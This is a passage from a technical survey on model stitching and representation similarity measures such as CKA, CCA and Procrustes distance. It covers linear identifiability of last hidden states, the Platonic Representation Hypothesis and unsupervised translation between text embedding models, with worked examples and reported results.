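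Another response is direct matching, which trains the stitch without labels and largely prevents the out-of-distribution states that Balogh and Jelasity detected. But it can't rule out the class-centre trick near the top of a network. If the receiver's own states form tight clusters, the stitch can map each of the sender's class centres to the matching centre in the receiver and leave very little error. A network that recognises digits by colour and one that recognises them by shape could pass this test on images with both cues, because their late states would both encode the image's class but not how the network worked it out.

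Direct matching also takes no account of which directions the receiver's later layers depend on. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Model Stitching by Functional Latent Alignment*, propose a compromise. Their stitch must reproduce the receiver's states at the join and at every later layer up to the one before the output. If rₗ(x) is the receiver's own state at layer l and r̂ₗ(x) is its state when it runs on the stitched input, training minimises the average over inputs of

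Σₗ Cₗ ‖r̂ₗ(x) − rₗ(x)‖ / ‖rₗ(x)‖

The weights Cₗ are equal by default, and dividing by the size of the normal state keeps any one layer from dominating. The method uses no labels and ignores the final output, so it doesn't directly train the stitch to produce right answers.

Athanasiadis and colleagues tested this on ResNet-18s by giving the stitch ways to succeed that did not depend on the two networks holding the same information. In one experiment, they added a small marker for each class to the stitch's training images. Neither network had been exposed to these markers before. Stitches trained by task-loss matching relied on the markers and did worse on clean images. Functional latent alignment and direct matching kept their accuracy on clean images, although they too used the markers in some stitches between networks trained on different datasets. In another experiment, they trained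 the stitch on adversarial images, which contain tiny changes designed to make a network misclassify them. The ordinary networks in the study classified none of these correctly, but two of them joined by task-loss matching gained some accuracy on adversarial images and lost accuracy on normal ones. That gain is a flaw in task-loss matching as a measure of similarity, because neither network could classify adversarial images on its own.

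Their most useful test for the class-centre trick was to train the stitch on only some of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and measure its accuracy on all ten. A stitch that had only memorised where to send a few clusters would be unlikely to place the others correctly. Every method lost accuracy when there were few training classes, but functional latent alignment lost the least when the sender and receiver had learned different tasks. When both had learned the same task, it clearly beat direct matching only if the stitch had been trained on a single class.

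The pattern that Hernandez and colleagues found persisted with the new objective. Late layers still worked in much earlier positions, even though the stitch had no access to labels. Athanasiadis and colleagues conclude that the pattern reflects how the networks function, not just training on correct answers. This favours the explanation that late states contain enough information for the receiver's remaining layers to work. Late states may still lack information that early ones contain, because the objective measures only what survives in the receiver from the join onwards, and those layers may discard most of the image.

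Mai and colleagues provide better evidence that a stitch can carry more than a fixed set of labels. They trained stitches between DINOv2 and SigLIP 2 on 1.1 million unlabelled general-purpose images, only to reproduce the receiver's usual final states. They then trained a linear classifier on those states to recognise satellite images. With DINOv2 as the sender, accuracy was 53.8%, compared with 54.7% for a stitch trained on satellite images. The general-purpose stitch can't have learned a separate mapping for each class of satellite image, so it must have carried over more widely useful features. But the models were joined after layer 22 of 24, so this is little evidence about whether they process images alike in earlier layers.

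None of these methods checks whether the sender itself uses the information the stitch takes from it. The idle neuron added to the XOR network earlier held x₁ without affecting the output, and a stitch could pass x₁ to a receiver that needed it. Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, shows that real stitches can draw on such unused directions, and that a stitch needs only a small set of states that produce the right behaviour. Grant instead learns a rotation for each network that puts the information driving behaviour into the same few coordinates in both. The experimenter then copies those coordinates from one state into another, undoes the rotation and lets the network continue. Many of the tests use small networks that read a row of symbols and must produce the same number of symbols. If the copied coordinates carry a count of five, a network that has read three symbols should now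 produce five. The copying has to work within each network as well as between them, in both directions, which excludes information that the sender merely stores. The method tests only one behaviour at a time, so two networks that pass may still differ in everything else they represent.

### When a stitch fails

A high penalty is also ambiguous, because training may have missed a good map. Balogh and Jelasity consider task-loss matching suitable for showing that two layers are not functionally similar. In principle they are right, because the method allows any state that works, so failure should mean that no permitted stitch would work. In practice this holds only if the search was thorough, as Mai and colleagues' satellite-image experiment showed. At the same join, the form of the stitch mattered as much as its training. Even with the better training, a linear stitch reached only 26.1% accuracy,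 about half that of the two-layer network. Smith and colleagues found that accuracy at a single join between clustered noise and a VGG19 network ranged from 40% to 80%, depending on the stitch's random starting weights.

A stitch can also fail because the sender is worse at separating the classes. Smith and colleagues could not stitch a network trained on Stylized ImageNet, a version of the photographs with misleading textures, into an ordinary ImageNet network. The best join reached 49.2% accuracy, compared with the receiver's 76.1%, while several joins in the opposite direction succeeded. They suspect that the sender's poor performance on its own task caused the failure.

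Stitching a network to itself is a useful control. Smith and colleagues tried penalising large weights in the stitch. With the heaviest penalty, a colour network stitched to the last layer of a digit network fell to 9.7% accuracy, about chance. The colour network stitched to itself at the same place reached only 10.3%, so the penalty had stopped the stitch from working, and the first result is not evidence of a real incompatibility between colour and shape.

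## What do similarity scores such as CKA say about whether states can be exchanged?

The result of a stitching experiment depends partly on how well the stitch was trained. Similarity scores avoid this problem because they are computed directly from the hidden states that two networks produce on the same inputs. But the calculation leaves out the receiver's later layers, so a score is only an indirect predictor of whether an exchange will succeed.

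### What CKA measures

Let X be the sender's table of hidden states, with one row per input and one column per neuron, and let Y be the receiver's table for the same inputs. The two layers may have different widths. After subtracting each column's mean, the matrix XXᵀ holds the inner product of every pair of states in the sender, and YYᵀ holds the same for the receiver. Linear CKA measures how well these two matrices line up:

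CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

Here ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1.

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proposed CKA for comparing networks. Rotating a layer's states, reordering its neurons or multiplying every state by the same number does not change the score. Applying a general linear map, which may stretch some directions more than others, does change it.

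CKA's designers wanted the score to change when a linear map stretches states more in some directions than in others, for two reasons. If a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, a linear map can usually turn its table of states, with one row per input and one column per neuron, into any other table of that size. A score that ignored all invertible linear maps would therefore rate all such layers the same. Stretching also affects training, because gradient descent learns fastest along the directions in which states vary most.

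Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) is an older method that does ignore invertible linear maps. It finds pairs of directions, one in each layer, along which the two sets of states are most strongly correlated, and averages the correlations. A variant called PWCCA gives more weight to directions that account for more of a layer's activity. Procrustes distance instead rotates one table to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining squared error. For tables scaled to the same size, it runs from 0 for a perfect fit to 2.

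Kornblith and colleagues show that CKA is closely related to CCA. Each table has principal components, which are uncorrelated directions ordered by how much the states vary along them. Let uᵢ be the pattern of the sender's i-th component over the inputs, scaled to length 1, and λᵢ its variance. Let vⱼ and μⱼ be the same for the receiver. Then

CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢ μⱼ (uᵢ·vⱼ)² / (√Σᵢλᵢ² √Σⱼμⱼ²)

CCA adds up the same squared overlaps without weighting them by variance. In CKA, a component with a hundredth of the largest variance in both layers counts for a ten-thousandth as much as the largest component.

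To test the scores, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 from different random initializations and looked for each layer's counterpart in the other networks. Balogh and Jelasity later applied the same check to stitching. CKA matched layers correctly 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression and between 1.4% and 15.1% for five versions of CCA. The gap was much smaller for transformers whose layers all had the same width, where every score did reasonably well. The test only checks which layer is most similar, so the best match could still be too poor for the receiving network to use.

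### A high score without a linear map, and a linear map without a high score

Two small examples show how far CKA can diverge from the existence of a usable stitch. The first uses three patterns over four inputs:

| Input | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ | Receiver's state (10a₁, a₂) | Sender's state (10a₁, a₃) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | (10, 1) | (10, 1) |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | −1 | (10, −1) | (10, −1) |
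| 3 | −1 | 1 | −1 | (−10, 1) | (−10, −1) |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | 1 | (−10, −1) | (−10, 1) |

Each pattern has mean zero, and the inner product of any two is zero. The only non-zero entry of YᵀX is therefore 10a₁·10a₁ = 400, while XᵀX and YᵀY each have 400 and 4 on the diagonal. This gives

CKA = 400² / (400² + 4²) = 160,000 / 160,016 ≈ 0.9999

Yet no linear map recovers a₂ from the sender. Since a₂ is uncorrelated with both a₁ and a₃, the best linear least-squares prediction of a₂ is 0 for every input. If the receiver's remaining layer outputs the sign of a₂, even a linear stitch trained on the task can get at most three of the four inputs right. The sender's state does determine a₂, which equals a₁ times a₃ on every input, but computing it requires multiplication. This is the XOR problem with 1 and −1 in place of 0 and 1.

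For the second example, suppose the sender's states vary equally along d uncorrelated directions. The receiver's states are the same except that one direction is t times as long. Then

CKA = (t² + d − 1) / (√d √(t⁴ + d − 1))

As t grows, the score falls towards 1/√d. With 100 directions, it is 0.80 when t is 3, 0.20 when t is 10, and close to 0.10 when t is 100. But a stitch that multiplies one coordinate by t reproduces the receiver's states exactly, so the stitching penalty is zero.

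The other scores also disagree about these pairs:

| Measure | First example | Second example (d = 100, t = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.9999 | 0.20 |
| Mean CCA correlation | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Procrustes distance (0 is a perfect fit) | 0.02 | 0.45 |
| Variance in the receiver's states that an affine map explains | 99% | 100% |
| Can an affine map recover everything? | No | Yes |

CCA detects the problem in the first example because it weights a₁ and a₂ equally. The share of variance explained is almost as misleading as CKA, since a₂ accounts for only 1% of the variance.

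Both effects extend beyond these examples. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) gives a bound showing that a small change to a table of states lowers CKA only in proportion to the square of the change. Replacing a₂ with a₃ changes the table by 14% of its size but lowers CKA by 0.0001. Conversely, *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows by calculation that strong noise irrelevant to the task can lower CKA between otherwise identical representations.

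### Do the scores track what networks can do?

Whether such cases matter in practice depends on what real networks keep in their smaller components. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, 2021) tested this on BERT, a language model that turns text into hidden states for use in other tasks. They deleted the principal components of its last layer one by one, starting with the smallest, and trained linear probes on what remained to tell positive from negative film reviews. They counted a change as detectable by a score once the measured distance between the original and reduced states exceeded that between the states of two BERT models trained from different random starts.

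| Measure | Components deleted before the change was detectable | Probe accuracy by then (80% at first) |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing before the difference measured by CKA exceeded that between two training runs. The smaller components contained information about sentiment. They are comparable to a₂ in the first example, which is a small component of the receiver's state.

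PWCCA failed a different test, which compared two BERT models that differed only in their random initialization. It rated their seventh layers as further apart than the seventh layer was from any other layer of its own network. CKA separated layers much better on this test. A score that gives small components more weight also picks up more of the random variation between training runs, so a score that is more sensitive in one test can be less accurate in the other.

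Ding and colleagues then measured how well each score ranked differences in performance. They picked a reference network or layer and computed its distance from many others. They then used rank correlation to compare the order of those distances with the order of the gaps in accuracy, where 1 means the two orders agree completely and 0 means they are unrelated.

| What varied, and which accuracy they compared | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
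|---|---|---|---|
| Layer and random start; sentiment probe | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| Deleted components and random start; sentiment probe | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| Random start of fine-tuning; sentences that defeat a word-overlap shortcut | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
| Random starts of both training stages; sentences with antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
| Random starts of both training stages; sentences with numbers | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |

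Procrustes distance was the most consistent, though its average lead was small. In the third row, the models did about equally well on ordinary text, but their accuracy on the difficult sentences ranged from 0% to nearly 60%. The scores partly predicted these differences from hidden states on ordinary text alone. In the last row, no score was of much use. Ding and colleagues didn't exchange any states, so their results bear on whether a score reflects information and behaviour, which is only part of what stitching requires.

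### Changing the score without changing the behaviour

CKA can also drop because of a few unusual inputs. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out what happens when some of a layer's states move a long way in one direction and the rest stay put. If ρ is the fraction that stays, CKA between the original and altered tables approaches

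ρ/(1 − ρ) × ‖average of the states that stay‖² / (average of ‖x‖² over all states) × √D

where D estimates how many dimensions the states effectively occupy. The formula also covers a single outlier, because centring makes it irrelevant which group moved. In that case the first factor is roughly one over the number of inputs. One sufficiently extreme state among tens of thousands can therefore bring CKA close to zero, even if all the others are identical.

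Such a move doesn't affect a receiver whose next layer doesn't use that direction, as with the idle neuron in the XOR example. Davari and colleagues showed something similar with 10,000 hidden states from a CIFAR-10 network. They moved all the states of one class in a direction that didn't cross the boundaries between classes. CKA between the original and moved states fell to almost 0, but a single linear classifier could still label both sets with over 90% accuracy.

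They also trained networks to have particular CKA scores while keeping their outputs the same. The original network's accuracy was 85.9%. It was 85.4% after training made the first and last layers score as similar, 85.5% after training made all the layers score as similar, and 85.4% after training made them all score as different. They produced grids of layer-by-layer scores that resembled a Christmas tree and a carrot. In one altered network they examined, training had moved a group of states from a single class away from the rest, as in their formula.

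Ordinary networks are not trained to make their CKA scores form a picture, and Davari et al. say that some of the changes they studied may not arise in many applications. But outliers do occur naturally. Davari et al. cite Nguyen et al., who traced the high CKA between many later layers of large networks to a few dominant inputs.

High scores can be uninformative as well. Davari and colleagues found fairly high CKA among the early layers of a normal CIFAR-10 network, one trained on random labels and an untrained one. The networks' filters looked very different, and linear probes showed that their states weren't equally useful. Stitching had the same difficulty with Bansal and colleagues' untrained sender.

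### Too few inputs

Unrelated layers can have a high CKA if the researcher uses too few inputs. Every state has a positive inner product with itself, so both similarity matrices have large numbers on the diagonal whatever the networks compute. In wide layers, these entries can account for most of the score.

Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximate formula for the score of two tables of independent random numbers. When both have P columns and N rows, it simplifies to P/(P + N + 1), which gives these values:

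| Width of both layers | 100 inputs | 1,000 inputs | 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 0.88 | 0.43 | 0.07 |
| 4,096 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.29 |

Real hidden states aren't independent random numbers, so their chance level will differ, but a CKA of 0.8 means little without a baseline. Murphy and colleagues compared image networks with recordings of brain activity from people viewing the same pictures. For one kind of recording, magnetoencephalography, ordinary CKA was just as high after the researchers shuffled the recordings so that they no longer matched the pictures.

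A corrected version, debiased CKA, removes the contribution of the diagonal, and its scores for the shuffled data were about zero. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) found the same advantage in language models, where adding noise or shuffling the correspondence between inputs raised ordinary CKA but not the debiased score. However, *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) shows that a common corrected estimator can give scores that are far too low when researchers record only a sample of the neurons. This is a serious problem for brain recordings but rarely for artificial networks, where every neuron is available.

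Searching for the best-matching pair of layers adds another bias. Two models with 24 layers each have 576 pairs, and the highest of 576 chance scores will be higher than a typical one. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, correct for both biases by shuffling the inputs of one network many times and repeating the whole calculation, including the search. They set a score to zero if it doesn't exceed a high percentile of the shuffled results. After this correction, much of the evidence from CKA that larger models grow more alike disappears.

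CKA scores also become more stable with more inputs. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that linear CKA between image models settled at about 10,000 images, while a version that emphasises each input's closest neighbours needed 30,000.

### Similarity depends on the observer

Removing these biases still doesn't settle whether a stretched copy of a layer should count as similar. For Almudévar and Ortega, that depends, like a stitching penalty, on which maps may connect the two layers. They build on the theory of usable information, which Xu and colleagues proposed in 2020 and which treats the permitted maps as an observer with limited abilities. For a sender state z₁, a receiver state z₂ and a set of permitted maps V, they define

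S(z₁ → z₂) = 1 − (smallest mean squared error of any map in V) / (variance of z₂)

This score is the share of the receiver's variance that the observer can recover from the sender. As with stitching, it is calculated in both directions and the lower value is kept.

Adding maps to V can't lower this score, just as allowing more stitches can't raise the penalty. Almudévar and Ortega checked this for rotations alone, rotations with an overall rescaling, and all affine maps, and the order held for every pair of layers they tested. In the second example above, an observer limited to rotation and rescaling recovers 60% of the variance, while one with affine maps recovers all of it. In the first example, an affine observer recovers nothing of a₂, but one that can also multiply recovers it completely.

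CKA ignores rotations and overall rescaling, so it should follow the score of an observer that can only rotate representations and rescale them overall. In fully connected image networks it did so closely, with one score accounting for 94% of the variation in the other. But CKA is only a proxy for that observer. An affine stitch can transform representations in more ways than the observer can, so it can work between layers with a low CKA.

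Stitching can fail between layers with a high CKA score. Rotating a stitch's output doesn't change its CKA with the receiver's own states, but it can make the output useless to the receiver, because the receiver's frozen layers can't undo the rotation.

Almudévar and Ortega also prove that representational similarity is sufficient but not necessary for functional similarity. If permitted maps can recover each layer's states exactly from the other's, and applying two permitted maps in a row is also permitted, then both layers support the same performance on every task whose answer the input determines. In their experiments, as the recoverable share approached 100%, the stitched network almost always reached at least 95% of the receiver's accuracy. Representational similarity isn't necessary because two networks can keep everything one task requires while discarding different details of the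 input. This fits their finding that stitched accuracy was often high despite large mapping errors.

The guarantee requires exact recovery, so a score close to 1 isn't enough. In the first example, the recoverable share under affine maps is 99%, but a receiver that depends on a₂ still fails. Almudévar and Ortega saw few failures of this kind, perhaps because they tested only image classifiers trained with labels. In such networks, the information the task needs tends to lie in the largest components. Kornblith and colleagues found that the last hidden layers of two CIFAR-10 networks shared about ten dimensions, one for each class. Ding and colleagues' results suggest that small losses of information are more likely to cause failures in language models, but Almudévar and Ortega didn't test any transformers.

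### What a high or low score licenses

If CKA is exactly 1 on the inputs tested, some rotation and rescaling turns the sender's centred states into the receiver's, so an affine stitch with no penalty exists for those inputs. The receiver may still be unable to use the states unchanged. The XOR networks A and B have a CKA of 1, but B's last layer got three of four answers wrong on A's raw states.

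A score slightly below 1 supports a much weaker conclusion than a score of exactly 1. Suppose the receiver's states have two uncorrelated components with variances 1 and v, and the sender has only the first. CKA is then 1/√(1 + v²). At a score of 0.95, the missing component could have a third of the variance of the first, and at 0.99 it could have a seventh. Such a score shows that the two layers' dominant patterns agree, but a stitch may still fail if the receiver needs anything else.

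A low score, if outliers aren't responsible, shows that neither layer is close to a rotated and rescaled copy of the other. It doesn't rule out an exact affine map. In the second example the score can't fall below 1/√d, but it could if the stretched direction had started with less variance than the others. Only a score of exactly 0 excludes linear prediction, because every neuron in one layer is then uncorrelated with every neuron in the other. Even then a nonlinear map may work. For example, a layer containing only a₂ has a CKA of 0 with the layer (10a₁, a₃), even though the second layer completely determines the first.

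Someone who wants to exchange states learns more from fitting the kind of map they intend to use and testing it on new inputs than from computing CKA. They should report the error separately for each component of the receiver's states, because an average would hide the loss of a₂. Running the receiver on the mapped states then shows which errors matter.

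## Why would separately trained networks have compatible representations?

Stitching experiments and similarity scores can show that two networks are compatible, but not why separate training runs produce compatible states. The most rigorous explanation concerns the last hidden state. A network's output probabilities nearly determine that state, so two networks with the same outputs have little freedom to differ there.

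### Equal outputs force a linear relation

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, prove this for networks that compute probabilities in the most common way. Let f(x) be the last hidden state for an input x, a vector of M numbers. Every possible output y, such as a class or a next token, has a learned vector g(y) of the same length. The network gives y the probability

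p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ_z exp(f(x)·g(z))

where the sum runs over all possible outputs z. Most image classifiers and language models fit this formula. Now suppose that a second network, with its own f′ and g′, gives exactly the same probabilities.

1. Choose a reference output y₀ and take the logarithm of p(y|x)/p(y₀|x). The sum cancels, which leaves f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)).
2. The second network has the same ratios, so f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)) = f′(x)·(g′(y) − g′(y₀)).
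3. Write this equation for M different outputs. Make the difference vectors the columns of two matrices, L for the first network and L′ for the second. The equations become Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x).
4. If L and L′ are invertible, then f(x) = Af′(x), where A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀ is also invertible.

The matrix A is the same for every input, so an affine stitch could apply it and have no penalty. The proof relies on these assumptions:

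- Both networks use the formula above, with last hidden states of the same length M.
- They give the same probability to every output for every input. Having the same most likely answer is not enough.
- Some set of M + 1 outputs gives M linearly independent difference vectors in both networks. Roeder and colleagues call this the diversity condition.

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) show in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that only one of the networks has to meet the diversity condition if its hidden states also vary in all M directions.

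The idle neuron in the XOR example shows why the condition matters, because the neuron's activity can't be inferred from the outputs. GPT-2, an early language model, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and at most 1,600 numbers in its last hidden state, so it can easily meet the condition. A CIFAR-10 classifier has only ten classes, so its outputs can determine at most nine dimensions of the last hidden state. This is consistent with Kornblith and colleagues' finding that two such networks shared only about ten dimensions in their last hidden layers.

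The theorem doesn't cover earlier layers, because networks can compute the same last state in different ways. Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences, using CCA on the principal components of their states. The models' last layers were much more strongly correlated than the three earlier layers tested. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to these models, since they differ in width and in their outputs, but the result suggests that something like it holds approximately. In small image models, the correlation rose with training data and network size.

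### Nearly equal outputs are not enough

Real networks never have exactly equal outputs. The standard measure of the gap between two sets of probabilities is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average over inputs of

Σ_y p(y|x) log(p(y|x) / p′(y|x))

Nielsen and colleagues prove that the KL divergence between two networks' output distributions can be arbitrarily small even when no linear map relates their last states. In one example, the output vectors of several classes are spaced around a circle, and each input's state points towards the vector of its class. A second network has the classes in a different order around the circle, and each cluster of states has moved with its class. For some orderings, no linear map relates the two networks' states. Lengthening the output vectors while keeping the states fixed makes both networks more confident in the same answers, so the KL divergence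 shrinks towards zero. In a simulation, lengthening the vectors from 3 to 18 reduced the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean CCA correlation between the states never rose above 0.001.

The theorem still holds because the two networks differ on unlikely answers. Given an image of a truck, one network might assign "ship" a thousand times the probability of "horse", and the other might do the reverse. The KL divergence gives these answers almost no weight because their probabilities are tiny, but the proof relies on their log-ratios as much as on those of likely answers. For the same reason, two networks can both reach almost zero training loss and have unrelated last states.

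Nielsen and colleagues observed a similar reordering in ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 whose last hidden state had only two dimensions. In one network, trucks lay between automobiles and ships, and in another, between automobiles and horses. The test losses were 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean CCA correlation was 0.55. This is evidence that equal performance doesn't guarantee similar states. It is weaker evidence that networks with nearly equal outputs can have different states, because the KL divergence between these two networks' outputs was about 1.1, and two dimensions are very few for ten classes.

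They also define a stricter distance, ε, which compares rescaled log-probabilities and takes the worst case over labels and inputs. The dissimilarity between two networks' states, scored from 0 to 1, can be at most 2Mε, where M is the number of values in each state. For states with 768 values, this guarantee is useful only if ε is below 1/1,536. Even the CIFAR-10 networks with two-dimensional states weren't close enough for the guarantee to apply. In simulations, however, wider networks had both closer outputs and more similar states, so ordinary training may favour compatibility more than the guarantee alone implies.

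### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a broader explanation that would cover networks with different tasks and even different kinds of data. It suggests that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, since photographs and sentences are both products of the same world. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things.

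"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three reasons why separately trained networks have compatible representations. Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and training favours simple solutions among those that work.

They also give a mathematical argument for an idealised world of discrete events. In it, a network learns to distinguish pairs of observations that occur close together in time from random pairs. Under mild conditions, the best solution makes the inner product of the states for observations a and b equal, up to a constant, to

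log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))]

This quantity measures how much more often a and b occur together than they would by chance. If every event has one photograph and one description, two photographs occur together exactly as often as the matching descriptions. An image network and a text network would then learn the same inner products, so after centring, a rotation or reflection would map one set of states onto the other. Real captions don't match photographs one-to-one, because many photographs fit "a dog on a beach".

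For evidence, Huh and colleagues mostly used a score based on neighbours. For each input, they found the ten other inputs with the most similar states in each network, then calculated the fraction that appeared in both lists. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were more similar to each other. With 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions, better language models also had more neighbours in common with vision models. But the score reached only 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether that counts as strong alignment.

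### How much do image and text models share?

When Gröger and colleagues corrected for chance, the correlation between a language model's ability and its alignment with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for alignment measured by linear CKA, but stayed near 0.85 for alignment measured by shared neighbours. They conclude that models increasingly share the same neighbours but not the same distances.

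In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) object that ten neighbours out of 1,024 is a coarse test. In such a small collection, the nearest match to a photograph of a car may be just another vehicle. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million, the score for one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of two vision models or two language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. The mixed pair's score stayed stable if the neighbourhood was always 1% of the collection. Image and text models therefore seem to form similar broad categories but arrange the members of each category differently. Koepke and colleagues also found that, among recent language models, those with better reasoning scores no longer align better with vision models.

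Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, attribute part of this last result to poor captions. Across 21 language models, alignment with a vision model correlated at 0.46 with general knowledge when the captions were short, noisy ones from Wikipedia. With detailed captions written by people, the correlation was 0.66, and it was still 0.59 when those captions were cut to a tenth of their length. About 100 dimensions captured most of the alignment on the Wikipedia data, out of the 1,536 to 5,120 in the language models. But the collections again had only 1,024 items, so these results don't answer the objection about fine detail.

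Caption wording causes another problem. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) reports that raw scores mix how well a language model matches the image model on the content of a scene with how much the language model's states change with the wording. It finds that correcting for this changes which models rank highest. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a philosophical objection that convergence between models is not yet evidence that they recover the structure of reality. This objection matters for the hypothesis, but not for whether two networks can exchange states.

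In *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026) compare directions instead of neighbours. They reduced the states of 44 vision and language models to a common number of dimensions with equal variance, and fitted one rotation for each pair of models. Then they tested whether the step from one concept to another, such as "cat" to "dog", pointed the same way in both models.

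| Pair of models | Cosine between steps | Cosine between positions |
|---|---|---|
| Two language models | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| Two vision models | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| One of each | 0.49 | 0.25 |

Positions match less well partly because they include each model's average state. An affine stitch can correct a constant offset by adding a vector, so the steps are a better guide to whether a stitch could work. These figures are for averages over many examples of each concept; for individual images and captions, the cosines between steps were 0.18 to 0.28 lower.

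### Translation without paired examples

If two models' geometries match closely enough, it should be possible to find the map between them without knowing which states correspond, much as one could align two unlabelled star charts by the pattern of the stars. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, did this for text embeddings, the single vectors that search systems use to represent whole passages. Their method, vec2vec, trains small networks to map embeddings from each model into a shared space and out again. The training aims to make the translations indistinguishable from real embeddings to a separate network trained to tell them apart, to recover the original embedding when a translation is translated back, and to preserve the relations between passages. The two models' training embeddings came from different sets of a million passages.

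To test a translation, Jha and colleagues looked for the closest genuine embedding among 8,192 candidates and checked whether it came from the same passage. These are five of the 20 translations they tested between five models:

| Translation | Average cosine | Correct match | Correct match if left untranslated | Correct match on medical records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite to GTR | 0.80 | 99% | 0% | 60% |
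| Stella to GTR | 0.82 | 100% | 0% | 56% |
| GTE to Granite | 0.75 | 95% | 0% | 9% |
| GTR to E5 | 0.83 | 84% | 0% | 1% |
| GTE to Stella | 0.89 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last row doesn't show that vec2vec works, because the embeddings already matched without translation. The same is true of all six translations among GTE, Stella and E5, which were all built on an earlier model, BERT. In the other 14 translations, vec2vec found the right passage 82 to 100% of the time, while untranslated embeddings almost never did.

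Jha and colleagues trained vec2vec on search questions and Wikipedia answers. When they tested it on medical records, its translations from GTR to E5 almost never picked out the right patient record, although their average cosine similarity was still 0.82. A translation can therefore preserve the general character of a text but lose the details that distinguish it from similar texts.

The map appears to be simple. Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, sorted each model's embeddings into clusters, paired the clusters across models by their pattern of similarities, and fitted a nearly pure rotation. The method matched or beat vec2vec with 60,000 examples instead of 2 million. This is close to what Huh and colleagues' argument implies. But developers train embedding models specifically to place related texts close together, so hidden states in the middle of an ordinary language model may not match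 as well.

### Shared content and shared coordinates

Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) propose a theory of those middle layers in *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*. They generated artificial languages from a hierarchy of rules, in which abstract symbols expand into more specific ones and finally into words. Two languages shared the upper rules but had different lower rules and words. The best way to predict the next word is to infer the abstract symbols from the words so far, then work back down to a particular word. If successive layers carry out these steps, the first and last layers must deal with one specific language, while the middle layers can represent what both languages share.

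In transformers trained on the artificial languages, the representations of a sentence and its translation were most similar in the middle layers, as predicted. This was true even when a separate transformer learned each language. OLMo-3-7B, a real language model, showed a similar pattern for English and Polish.

Two networks' representations can have similar geometry even if the same direction means different things in each. Doshi and colleagues found that the two languages came to share directions within one transformer only when enough of the training sentences mixed both. Two separately trained models have no such mixed sentences to align their coordinates, so a stitch has to learn the conversion.

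Their coordinates are weakly related, though. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) matched each neuron in one language model to the most similar neuron in another, then measured the correlation on new sentences. The correlation averaged 0.27 with the original coordinates and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference is small, but the original coordinates matched better in all 12 pairs of models. CKA can't detect this difference because it ignores rotation, and the identifiability theorem doesn't predict it because the theorem allows any invertible matrix. The original coordinates still matched much less well than the best rotation, so the relationship is far too weak to make raw states interchangeable.

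### Which layers and models should be compatible?

Theory's firmest prediction is that an affine map should connect the last hidden states of two language models that have the same vocabulary and width and assign nearly the same probabilities, even to unlikely tokens. Experiments also favour late layers. In *Ventriloquist LLMs*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) found that affine maps between language models worked only in the last one or two layers. A map that works there is weak evidence of similar computation, since the last state mainly has to encode what the model will output. Classifiers with few classes have to match in even fewer dimensions than language models do.

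Nielsen and colleagues note that identifiability is still an open problem for intermediate layers. Doshi and colleagues' theory suggests that models processing the same content in different languages are best joined at their middle layers. The theory predicts similar neighbourhoods, but this doesn't guarantee that an affine map will be accurate enough for the receiving model. Joins between image and language models should carry broad categories better than fine distinctions. In every case, large networks trained on plenty of similar data are better candidates than small ones, because their outputs and internal states tend to be more similar.

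## Can one language model continue from another's hidden states?

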